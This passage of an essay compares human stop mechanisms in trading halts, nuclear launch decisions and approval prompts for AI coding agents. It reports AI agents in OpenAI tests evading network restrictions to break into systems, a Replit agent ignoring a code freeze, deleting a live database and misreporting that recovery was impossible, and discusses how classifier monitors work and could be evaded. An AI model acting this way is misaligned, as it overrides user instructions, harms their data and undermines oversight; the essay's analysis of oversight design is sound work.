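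The five-second pause seems to have worked much better. CME Group testified that the E-mini reopened at about 1056.50 and rose to 1097 within three minutes, a gain of nearly 4%. The price had been falling for over four minutes but turned within seconds of the pause, and it kept rising even though the fund's program went on selling until about 2:51. A single recovery can't prove that the pause caused it, however.

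Other automatic stops made things worse that afternoon. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause after sharp price moves so that staff could assess the market. When many of these firms paused at about the same time, they withdrew their buy orders while everyone else could still trade. Some sell orders were then matched with placeholder bids of a cent, which dealers had posted without expecting anyone to accept them. The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in some shares while rival exchanges carried on. This supports part of the competition objection, because a stop that covers only some participants can leave the rest worse off. Regulators responded within weeks by introducing pauses for single shares that applied on every exchange. In April 2011 the exchanges proposed replacing these pauses with the present price bands, according to an SEC notice.

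People still disagree about what caused the crash. Euromoney's *Securities trading* quotes market participants who deny that the fund's sale was to blame. *The Flash Crash*, a study of trading records for the E-mini, found that high-frequency traders did not cause it and traded much as they had on the previous three days. The exchanges did not need to settle this to stop trading, because a halt triggered by price works whether the cause is a badly designed program, a panic or something nobody anticipated.

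That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made at least 60% away from the 2:40 price, so somebody who had sold at half price was stuck with the loss. Even here, where officials could undo a trade with a ruling, they undid only the most extreme ones.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because it had no working stop of its own. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a technician who had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the signal that had once switched this function on, so customer orders carrying that signal started it again. The function no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept buying and selling.

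To fill 212 customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. It ended up with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and a bet of about $3.15 billion against 74 others. It lost an average of about $10 million a minute. Exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved by at least 30%, so Knight bore nearly all of the loss.

Knight's staff had quite a lot of time to intervene, although the case is often cited to show that machines fail too fast for people to stop them. From 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the fault. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts. Senior staff also saw a large position building up at the opening, but they had no rule on when to disconnect. They looked for the fault while the system kept trading.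 One attempted repair removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old function there too.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. If the $6.65 billion built up at an even pace, it grew by about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have taken effect within roughly a second, faster than any person could have acted. A person could still have prevented the episode some days earlier, since the SEC thought that a simple double-check of the installation might have revealed the missed server. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight paid a further $12 million to settle the case.

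### The halts of March 2020

The current market-wide halts were first used when the Covid-19 pandemic reached the United States. The S&P 500 fell 7% on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, and each time trading stopped for 15 minutes. On 16 March the halt came one second after the market opened.

The mechanism worked, with exchanges promptly halting more than 9,000 securities and every company in the S&P 500 trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Anyone who needed to sell therefore had to wait up to half an hour. The weakest part of the process was manual, as CME's staff stopped the related futures by hand after hearing of the halt on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and some 4,400 contracts were traded in the meantime. Such a delay could matter, because in 2010 the same kind of contract lost 1.7% in 15 seconds.

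It is less certain whether the halts calmed anybody. The MWCB Working Group concluded that they had, because prices became steadier afterwards. The SEC found this inconclusive. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, when there was little earlier trading to compare with, and prices normally become steadier as the morning goes on. The SEC accepted, however, that the halts had done no apparent harm.

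Pauses in single shares also became more common, affecting over 28% of the stocks on the two main US exchanges in March, compared with 1.4% in January, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*. Markets Media points out that these pauses sometimes hide a share's true price and stop it recovering after a sharp fall.

### The magnet effect

A more serious charge is that a halt can bring about the panic it is meant to interrupt. Suppose an investor has to sell today and sees the market nearing the trigger. Let *q* be the chance that trading stops before they have sold, *K* the cost of being locked in, and *C* the extra loss from selling immediately into a falling market. It makes sense to sell at once if

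$$qK > C$$

But each investor who sells pushes the price closer to the trigger, which raises *q* for everyone else. This is called the "magnet effect" because the threshold pulls the price towards itself.

The best-known example is China in January 2016. A new rule halted trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. The index hit both limits on 4 January, the rule's first day. On 7 January it hit the first limit again, then the second about two minutes after trading resumed, and the market closed less than half an hour after opening. That evening the regulator suspended the rule, saying that its magnet effect had done more harm than good.

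Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. But the rule's design made *K* large, because after the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would stop everyone from trading until the next day. The American halt of October 1997 had a similar design and result. Trading resumed with the Dow down 4.5%, and a government Working Group reported that prices then fell rapidly to the second trigger at about 7%. Because less than an hour of trading remained, the second halt closed the market for the day.

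Evidence from March 2020 points against a magnet effect, in which an approaching halt makes prices fall faster. In 2016 an SEC advisory subcommittee had cited China in recommending that the first US trigger move from 7% to 10%, but the exchanges kept it at 7%. On 11 March 2020 the S&P 500 fell just over 6% without reaching that trigger. On 16 March it fell 12.18% without reaching the second trigger, at 13%. WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. However, the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they approached the threshold. A magnet effect would explain this, but so would traders still reacting to bad news.

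There are too few cases to settle the matter. The S&P 500 has fallen 7% during a day only 16 times since 1962. But the cases fit the inequality. Selling sped up where the next trigger was close and would shut the market for the day, and there was little sign of this where the next trigger was six percentage points away and would halt trading for only another 15 minutes. If that is right, China's mistake was more in where it set its thresholds than in having them.

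### Whether an automatic stop is a human refusal

When a computer halts the market at 9:34 in the morning, no person has refused anything that day, so someone who wants human control might object that the exchanges have only replaced one machine's decision with another's.

People made the decision that matters years earlier, when officials with the authority to stop trading decided that it should not continue past a 7% fall, published the rule and bound every exchange to it. The computer only detects when the market has fallen that far. A commander who limits in advance what an air-defence system may shoot at also decides ahead of time, but those limits permit the machine to fire, while a trading halt makes it stop. If the forecast behind a halt is wrong, the result is usually a needless wait.

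The objection applies more strongly to what happens after trading stops. The officials who approved the thresholds in 2012 had no information about the pandemic, and a halt makes up for this only if someone uses the time to think. The five-second halt in 2010 was long enough for new orders to arrive but hardly long enough for anyone to deliberate. Fifteen minutes is enough, but US trading then resumes by default, without anyone having to judge that it is safe. The only refusal comes from individual traders who choose to stay out.

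Restarting automatically after a fixed pause is reasonable for a stock market, where a long closure itself does damage. For a step that cannot be undone, the trigger should leave the system stopped until a named person restarts it. Knight needed this kind of stop, because its server would have resumed sending faulty orders after any fixed pause.

### What carries over to AI

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on controlling advanced AI, cites trading halts as a stop whose rules were written "when everyone was calm". It asks where the equivalent line for AI would lie and how anyone would measure it, but does not answer.

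Trading halts are hard to copy for AI because markets have an unusually good trigger. The S&P 500 is a widely accepted measure of how far prices have fallen, it is updated every second, and no single trader controls it. Nothing comparable measures how close an AI system is to causing irreversible harm. Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI developers to publish how long they take to build and to check a system. A rule could halt development when checking falls too far behind, much as a waiting period for new models would, but the developer produces both numbers and could make them look better by checking less thoroughly.

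Simpler triggers are available for some dangers. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that, between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The missed warning resembles Knight's 97 emails. A rule that any unauthorised connection stops the test until someone has explained it needs no agreed measure of catastrophe. The rule would miss harm that crosses no such boundary, and a capable agent might learn to avoid triggering it, whereas a fall in share prices shows up in the index automatically.

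False alarms are also more disruptive in AI training than in stock trading. A needless market halt delays investors by 15 minutes, so exchanges can set a cautious threshold. Halting the training of an AI model for a month sets its developer back much further, which gives the developer a reason to argue for a higher threshold, or to hurry through the risky work before reaching it, which would also be a magnet effect. And if the threshold turns out to be too high, no official can cancel the result that evening, as exchange officials did with the worst trades of 2010.

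Trading halts also work because one regulator can impose them on every US exchange. An AI rule that bound only some developers would be closer to what happened on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when some firms and one exchange held back while everyone else kept trading.

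## Nuclear launch: keeping the decision human while rivals do the same

Critics can object to requiring a human decision on nuclear launch on grounds of both competition and speed. No regulator can bind the United States, Russia and China the way the SEC can stop trading on every US exchange, and a leader of any of the three would have only minutes to decide how to respond to a nuclear attack. The United States and China have still said in writing that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

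### The minutes before a launch order

A nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States from Russia, and about 15 from a submarine nearer the coast, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. The United States keeps some of its nuclear missiles in silos whose locations its rivals know. Under a policy called "launch under attack", the president can fire those missiles before incoming warheads destroy them.

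*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) times the steps of such a decision. Bruce Blair was a missile launch officer before he researched nuclear command. The table condenses his timeline, which starts when the Russian missiles launch. The last column is a judgement about what software could speed up.

| Minutes | Step | Could automation shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | A satellite detects the heat of the missiles' engines | Already automatic |
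| 1–4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that the attack is real | Yes |
| 4–10 | Officers reach the president and advisers, and a commander explains the options | Partly |
| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles and confirm the attack | Hardly, because the missiles must first come into view |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates | Only by taking the decision away |
| 17–20 | The Pentagon checks the president's identity and sends the order | Yes |
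| 20–22 | Launch crews check the order, unlock the missiles and send the launch signal | Yes |
| 22–27 | US missiles leave their silos | No |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode | No |

On these figures, the president has about seven minutes to decide. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis estimates two or three minutes at best. If the missile comes from a nearby submarine, the president may have no time, because the other steps in Blair's timeline take 15 minutes before the first US missile leaves its silo.

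Automation could therefore give the president more time. If software saved three minutes on the warning and briefing and two on sending the order, the president would have twelve minutes instead of seven. But some of the slow steps are also checks. A warning team that takes three minutes to judge the evidence may notice something odd about it, and a president who receives a finished assessment from a computer has little basis for questioning it.

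The president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. Blair notes that the senior advisers on the call only listen unless the president asks for their views. If officers doubt that an order is legal, they are more likely to consult the president and get it changed than to refuse it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). In practice, one person holds the authority to refuse, and nobody can recall the missiles after launch.

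That person can refuse by doing nothing, because the missiles stay where they are without an order. The deadline therefore applies only to approving a launch. The speed objection is that holding fire may mean losing the silo missiles and perhaps the means to command the rest.

### Two false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the Pentagon and at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Missile crews received a preliminary warning, fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Meanwhile, officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and after about six minutes they concluded that the alarm was false. A test scenario had entered the live warning system from a NORAD computer. In Blair's timeline of a real attack, officers would be trying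 to reach the president about six minutes in.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner and killed 269 people. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He told them it was a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and the ground radars had detected nothing. He later said he had thought the odds that the attack was real were about even. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

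Petrov had no authority to launch missiles or veto a launch, and his superiors could have waited for the radars whatever he reported. Historians therefore disagree about how close the world came to war that night. He expressed doubt in his report, when a confident report would have gone up to leaders who already feared an attack.

His main argument would not have helped at NORAD four years earlier, where the false attack was a large one and the officers had to check the sensors directly. An advocate of automation could fairly point out that a simple rule requiring satellites and radars to agree would have rejected the 1983 alarm. The same rule might have failed in 1979, because the fault was in the computers that combined the warning data, and a rule running on those machines might have received false reports from both kinds of sensor. The officers could check the warning without relying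 on those computers. A radio link to friendly aircraft could have given a Patriot crew a similar separate check in 2003.

We can't tell from these two alarms how often people catch false ones. A false alarm that nobody caught could have started a war, so historians can study only the cases in which somebody caught it. People also make the opposite mistake, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did when they took an airliner for an attacking aircraft.

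### The argument for a faster answer

An attacker who believes that the other side's leader will hesitate for ten minutes might expect a surprise strike to destroy the silos, the bombers on the ground and the leader, leaving little to retaliate with. If the attacker expects an immediate response, it has much less to gain. On this argument, the expectation of a slow decision is dangerous even if no leader ever has to make one, because it makes a first strike more tempting.

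American officers made this case long before AI. A 1968 history of Strategic Air Command, later published by the National Security Archive, suggests that "a fire on warning doctrine was the best military answer" to Soviet submarines that could hit missile silos with little notice. In 2019 two American defence scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed an AI-based system that would carry out responses the president had chosen beforehand. They argued that faster and stealthier missiles could soon leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide and give an order.

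Their proposal resembles a trading halt, but a mistaken halt only delays investors, and a mistaken launch starts a nuclear war.

The trade-off can be written down. Let $a_h$ be the yearly chance of a deliberate first strike if a person decides on the response, and $a_m$ the chance if a machine does. Let $f$ be the number of convincing false alarms a year, and $e$ the extra chance that the machine fires on one when a person would not. If both kinds of war are equally bad, automation makes war less likely only if

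$$a_h - a_m > f e$$

With one convincing false alarm every ten years and an extra error rate of 1%, the right side is 0.1% a year. If the chance of a deliberate strike is already below 0.1% a year, automation would do more harm than good even if it deterred every such strike. Nobody knows the real figures, but the left side cannot exceed $a_h$, so the case for automation depends on both a fairly high risk of deliberate attack and very reliable software.

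A country can also deter an attacker without hurrying to launch. Submarines at sea are very hard to find, and they can retaliate hours or days later. In *Loose cannons*, Blair (2020) wanted the United States to give up launching on warning and to build a command system that could survive an attack. The present system might not survive one, and submarines are not much of a deterrent if nobody is left to give them orders. Building a system that can survive takes years and is expensive, but unlike faster software, it removes the reason for haste.

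### Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand"

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system that Western writers often call the "dead hand", to ensure retaliation if a first strike killed the leadership. Soviet forces tested it in November 1984 and put it into service soon afterwards. Much of what outsiders know about the system comes from former officers who gave interviews after the Cold War, especially Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on it.

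In these accounts, Soviet leaders would activate Perimeter during a crisis. The system then monitored sensors for the light, shaking and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and checked whether its links to the military leadership still worked. If it detected explosions and the links were dead, a small crew in a deep bunker gained the authority to launch. The crew could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

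Yarynich insisted that Perimeter's design included people, and that the Soviet Union had considered and rejected a version without a crew. Other former officials gave conflicting accounts of how automatic the system was, and no outsider has inspected it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, confirmed in a newspaper interview that it was still on duty. Russia has not published the crew's orders, so it is unclear whether the crew may refuse to launch or is only there to carry out a decision.

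Even a crew that was free to refuse would have had little information on which to base the decision. They would act only when nobody above them answered, so they could not ask anyone whether the sensors were right. By the standards Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, the crew had causal power but very poor epistemic access. The arrangement would still satisfy a rule that merely requires a human in the loop.

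Yarynich defended Perimeter by arguing that it gave leaders time. A leader who doubted a warning could activate the system and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. This is a good argument, and it shows that some automation can make it easier for a person to refuse. But this protection against a leader's mistake depends on the bunker crew not making a mistake. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so although the system could reassure Soviet leaders, it could hardly deter an attacker who didn't know it existed.

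### What governments wrote down and what officials said

The United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons.

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024), a Reuters report published by BusinessLIVE, notes that China's official summary made the same point. The two countries had never said this together before, and they have published no procedure for carrying it out. Their statement is also narrower than the American rule, because it covers the decision but not the warnings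 and advice that inform it.

Congress has moved more cautiously. A bill introduced in 2023 would have banned federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not pass. The defence act of December 2024 states as policy that AI should not weaken the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders, but the statement prohibits nothing. The ban on AI launch decisions in the Senate's 2026 defence bill would go further if it survives the negotiations. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that two bills on human responsibility in warfare, which Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June 2026, have not passed.

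Donald Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, and both governments published their agreement on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. They set up a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither text contains a promise about human control, although Xi said at the White House that AI should always stay under human control, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report.

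They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's published account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control. It does not mention military decisions, and presents the point as Xi's own rather than as something both leaders accepted. Trump announced "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

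Vladimir Putin joined Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen to declare that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set out no steps for managing them. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply.

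Bessent's version is broader than the 2024 sentence because it covers all military decisions, but it is less useful. A government can hold its rival to a published text, and officers can cite one when they design a system. Bessent's account does not define "major", and either side could later deny agreeing to it. The 2024 sentence is not a treaty, and Russia was not a party to it, but each government at least put it in its official record.

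On 30 November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a written agreement among more countries, the "Manchester Compact", to be agreed during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and the public should be confident that AI is used for good.

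The compact covers AI in general and does not mention nuclear weapons. Its members could add them, since six of the nine nuclear-armed states belong to the G20. But it proposes independent checks on developers, and armed forces would be much harder to persuade to accept them. American support is also doubtful. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

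### Why a rival might agree

The United States and China are each safer if a person in the other country can question a missile alarm before a nuclear launch. If Chinese software mistook a cloud for an American missile and launched in response, Americans would die, and China would then suffer the retaliation. In the race to build more capable AI, by contrast, a state that holds back may give its rival a lead, which is why competition with China is the usual argument against slowing down.

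Each side also has a reason to keep a person in charge whatever the other does. An automatic launch system makes retaliation more certain but raises the risk of starting a war by accident, and it does not win territory or customers. Bessent made a similar point when he said that the rule on military operations had "nothing to do with competition", while insisting that the United States must stay ahead in AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

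The competition objection is therefore much weaker here than for AI companies, but it still applies. A state that fears for its silos or its leadership has a reason to automate, as the Soviet Union did. That fear may grow. In 2023 the Pentagon estimated that China would probably have over 1,000 warheads by 2030 and expected it to hold many of them at higher readiness, according to the Reuters report. Missiles that are ready to fire at once give a government more reason to want a quick decision.

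A promise to leave the final decision to a person would also do little to limit competition over the earlier steps. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so they can decide faster than their opponents. He warned that commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. Both sides could keep the 2024 promise even if their leaders always approved the software's advice within two minutes.

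### Counting missiles and checking software

The best precedent for checking a promise between nuclear rivals is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them.

The United States and the Soviet Union could each check that the other was giving up its banned missiles. Each side declared how many missiles it had and where they were, and the other side's inspectors counted them, watched them being destroyed and confirmed that bases had closed. Inspectors could also make a limited number of short-notice visits each year. They named the site only after arriving in the country, and their hosts then had nine hours to get them there. For 13 years American inspectors stayed at the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia,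 and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. At Votkinsk the Americans measured large containers as they left and could X-ray them, because the factory still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one.

This was possible because a missile of that kind is many metres long, must be built in a factory and leaves it by road or rail. A total ban also helped, because even one banned missile was a violation if inspectors found it.

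Software has none of these properties. An engineer can copy it in seconds and hide it on any suitable computer. Changing one setting might turn a program that advises a president into one that sends launch orders. An inspector who sees an officer with a key can confirm that one route to a launch goes through a person, but not that every route does. A system like Perimeter would be even harder to verify, because it lies dormant in peacetime and an inspector would need to know what happens once somebody activates it. Neither side would let the other read the code of its nuclear command system, since a rival who understood it could look for ways to disable it.

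The INF Treaty led to a dispute over missile range, which inspectors could not determine by looking at a missile. Inspections ended in 2001. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that flew further than the treaty allowed, and Russia insisted that its range was under 500 kilometres. The United States withdrew in 2019. *'No winners in nuclear war'* (Hilotin, 2026) notes that New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no agreed successor. Any scheme for inspecting software would therefore have to start without a working one for missiles.

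Other states could still check compliance with some parts of a human-control rule. Governments could require launch equipment that works only when people turn physical switches, and show it to foreign inspectors without revealing any code. They could also invite observers to exercises in which a leader declines to launch. These demonstrations would not rule out a hidden second system, but a state that wanted one would have to build it, staff it and keep it secret.

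The new US-China incident channel could help with false alarms even if nobody can verify that either country keeps launch decisions human. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach the leaders of both countries. A call from Washington might have given Petrov's superiors another reason to doubt the alarm, if they had believed the caller. But a call over the new channel would have to arrive within minutes, and the US and China have yet to say who would answer it.

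A government can also check its own system without giving a rival access to it. Since 2020, the Nuclear Threat Initiative has campaigned for nuclear-armed states to conduct independent internal "fail-safe" reviews. Such a review cannot prove anything to a rival, but it can find faults like the one at NORAD, which a government has good reason to fix even if its rival does nothing. After the 1979 alarm, the United States built a separate test centre so that nobody would have to run simulated attacks on the computers used to detect real ones.

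## Approval prompts for AI agents that write and run code

A programmer working with an AI agent can get dozens of approval requests in an afternoon. Most are for something trivial, such as running a test, but a few are for something like deleting a database. The speed objection is fairly weak here, because waiting for an answer usually harms no one. The feasibility objection is much stronger, because people may have stopped reading the requests by the fiftieth one.

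### How an agent gets permission

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that read files, edit them, run commands and use the internet. The model proposes each action, and the program around it decides whether to carry it out. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a common order of checks, in which the program blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, allows anything on a list of safe ones, and sends the rest to a person. Designers sort the actions by how easily they can be undone and how much damage they could do.

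Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, read files freely but by default asked a person for approval before most edits, commands and network connections. This setting is now called manual mode. In auto mode, now the usual default, a second AI model called the classifier approves or denies most of these requests instead.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks an agent's actions against more than twenty blocking rules, which cover things like mass deletion of cloud storage and switching off security logs. Actions that change nothing, such as searching files, skip this check. So do edits to files inside the project, because programmers can review them afterwards and restore earlier versions. The classifier sees the user's instructions and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot sway it with a plausible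 excuse.

OpenAI's agent, Codex, runs most commands inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and requests approval only for actions that reach outside it. The user can have a second agent answer those requests. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a person in manual mode. The reviewing agent approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, so a person had to answer only three times.

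### What happens when nobody answers

Every approval system needs a default for when no human decision arrives in time. A manual prompt on a programmer's screen waits. When Claude Code runs unattended in manual mode, it blocks any action that needs approval unless the user has arranged for an answer beforehand, according to Anthropic's documentation. In auto mode, it also blocks an action if the classifier fails to return a verdict. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode returns decisions to the user. If no user is there, the program shuts down.

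Users can turn off approval prompts. OpenAI's documentation describes a full-access setting in which Codex has no sandbox and never stops for approval. Claude Code has a similar bypass mode, although an organisation can write rules that Anthropic's software still enforces in that mode.

### How carefully people read the prompts

Anthropic reported in its post on building auto mode that users accept 93% of permission prompts. In August, its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Neither rate by itself shows that users are careless, since OpenAI's reviewing agent approved about 99% of the requests it received.

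Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, in which people consider each request less carefully when they have to approve very many. At the rate in OpenAI's snapshot, a user in manual mode would reach 50 prompts after about 700 actions.

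The testers would have added little even as a second check. They caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to welcome this result. Its business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), though these customers chose the mode themselves and may differ in other ways. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had nothing of their own at stake. An engineer might read a command more carefully if it could delete their own company's data.

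Data from real projects partly addresses that doubt. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes and an AI model graded the harm, so this comparison cannot show that manual approval caused the difference.

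Many users respond to frequent prompts by switching them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. Many of these permissions covered everything run through a language such as Python, which allows almost any action. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had also allowed every command beginning with "python". Requiring approval for everything may therefore protect people less than requiring it for a few things, if users leave the prompts on only in the second case.

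### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users seem to require approval less often but interrupt their agents more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026, when manual approval was still the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also stopped the agent in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

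Anthropic infers that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. It argues that regulators should look at whether people can monitor an agent and intervene, and should not require a person to approve every action.

That reading is plausible, but many interruptions have little to do with preventing harm. In a sample of 500,000, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. And an interruption can only prevent harm that develops slowly enough for someone to notice. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database in nine seconds. Long turns are also hard to watch throughout, and by January 2026 about one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

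Interrupting an agent works well for mistakes that someone can fix afterwards, and these appear to be the great majority. Anthropic had its model Claude classify 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from customers using its API. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

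These estimates are rough because Claude judged each action separately, with a limited view of the customer's wider system, and manual checks showed that it sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Even if the 0.8% figure is right, it amounts to about 8,000 irreversible actions in that sample alone.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for people in the business software industry. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had spent nine days building an app by describing what he wanted in ordinary language. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

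Lemkin had already declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had repeated the instruction to the agent in eleven warnings written in capitals. This refusal came in time and he had the authority to make it, but it existed only as text in a conversation, and the agent ran the deletion anyway. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, written instructions influence what a model tries to do but do not change what the surrounding software allows. SaaStr says that Replit's platform had no way to enforce a freeze.

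Replit could have refused on Lemkin's behalf by blocking destructive commands on live data. Instead, it had given the agent access to a single database used for both testing and live data, which Lemkin had not realised. A hold would have disrupted almost nothing, since he wanted no changes that day.

The agent told Lemkin that it could not restore the deleted data, but he recovered it manually, according to Fortune (2025). Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback feature that covered database changes, according to The Stack. Lemkin came close to treating a recoverable loss as permanent because he relied on the agent for information about the damage. He told Fortune that he would now challenge a claim like the agent's.

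Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced changes within days. The company began to separate test databases from live ones, improved its restore function, gave the agent access to its documentation, and started work on a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but cannot change anything. SaaStr welcomed these changes but noted that the planning mode still does not enforce a freeze. Separating the databases probably helped most, because it protects live data even if the agent ignores its instructions while the user is asleep. According to Replit's current documentation, changes made during development no longer directly alter a published app's live data.

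### Asking only at irreversible steps

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale. It recommends human approval at "significant checkpoints", including irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. It also lists other high-stakes actions, unusual behaviour, and limits set by users, such as a maximum purchase price. MDDI's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), presents the framework as guidance to organisations.

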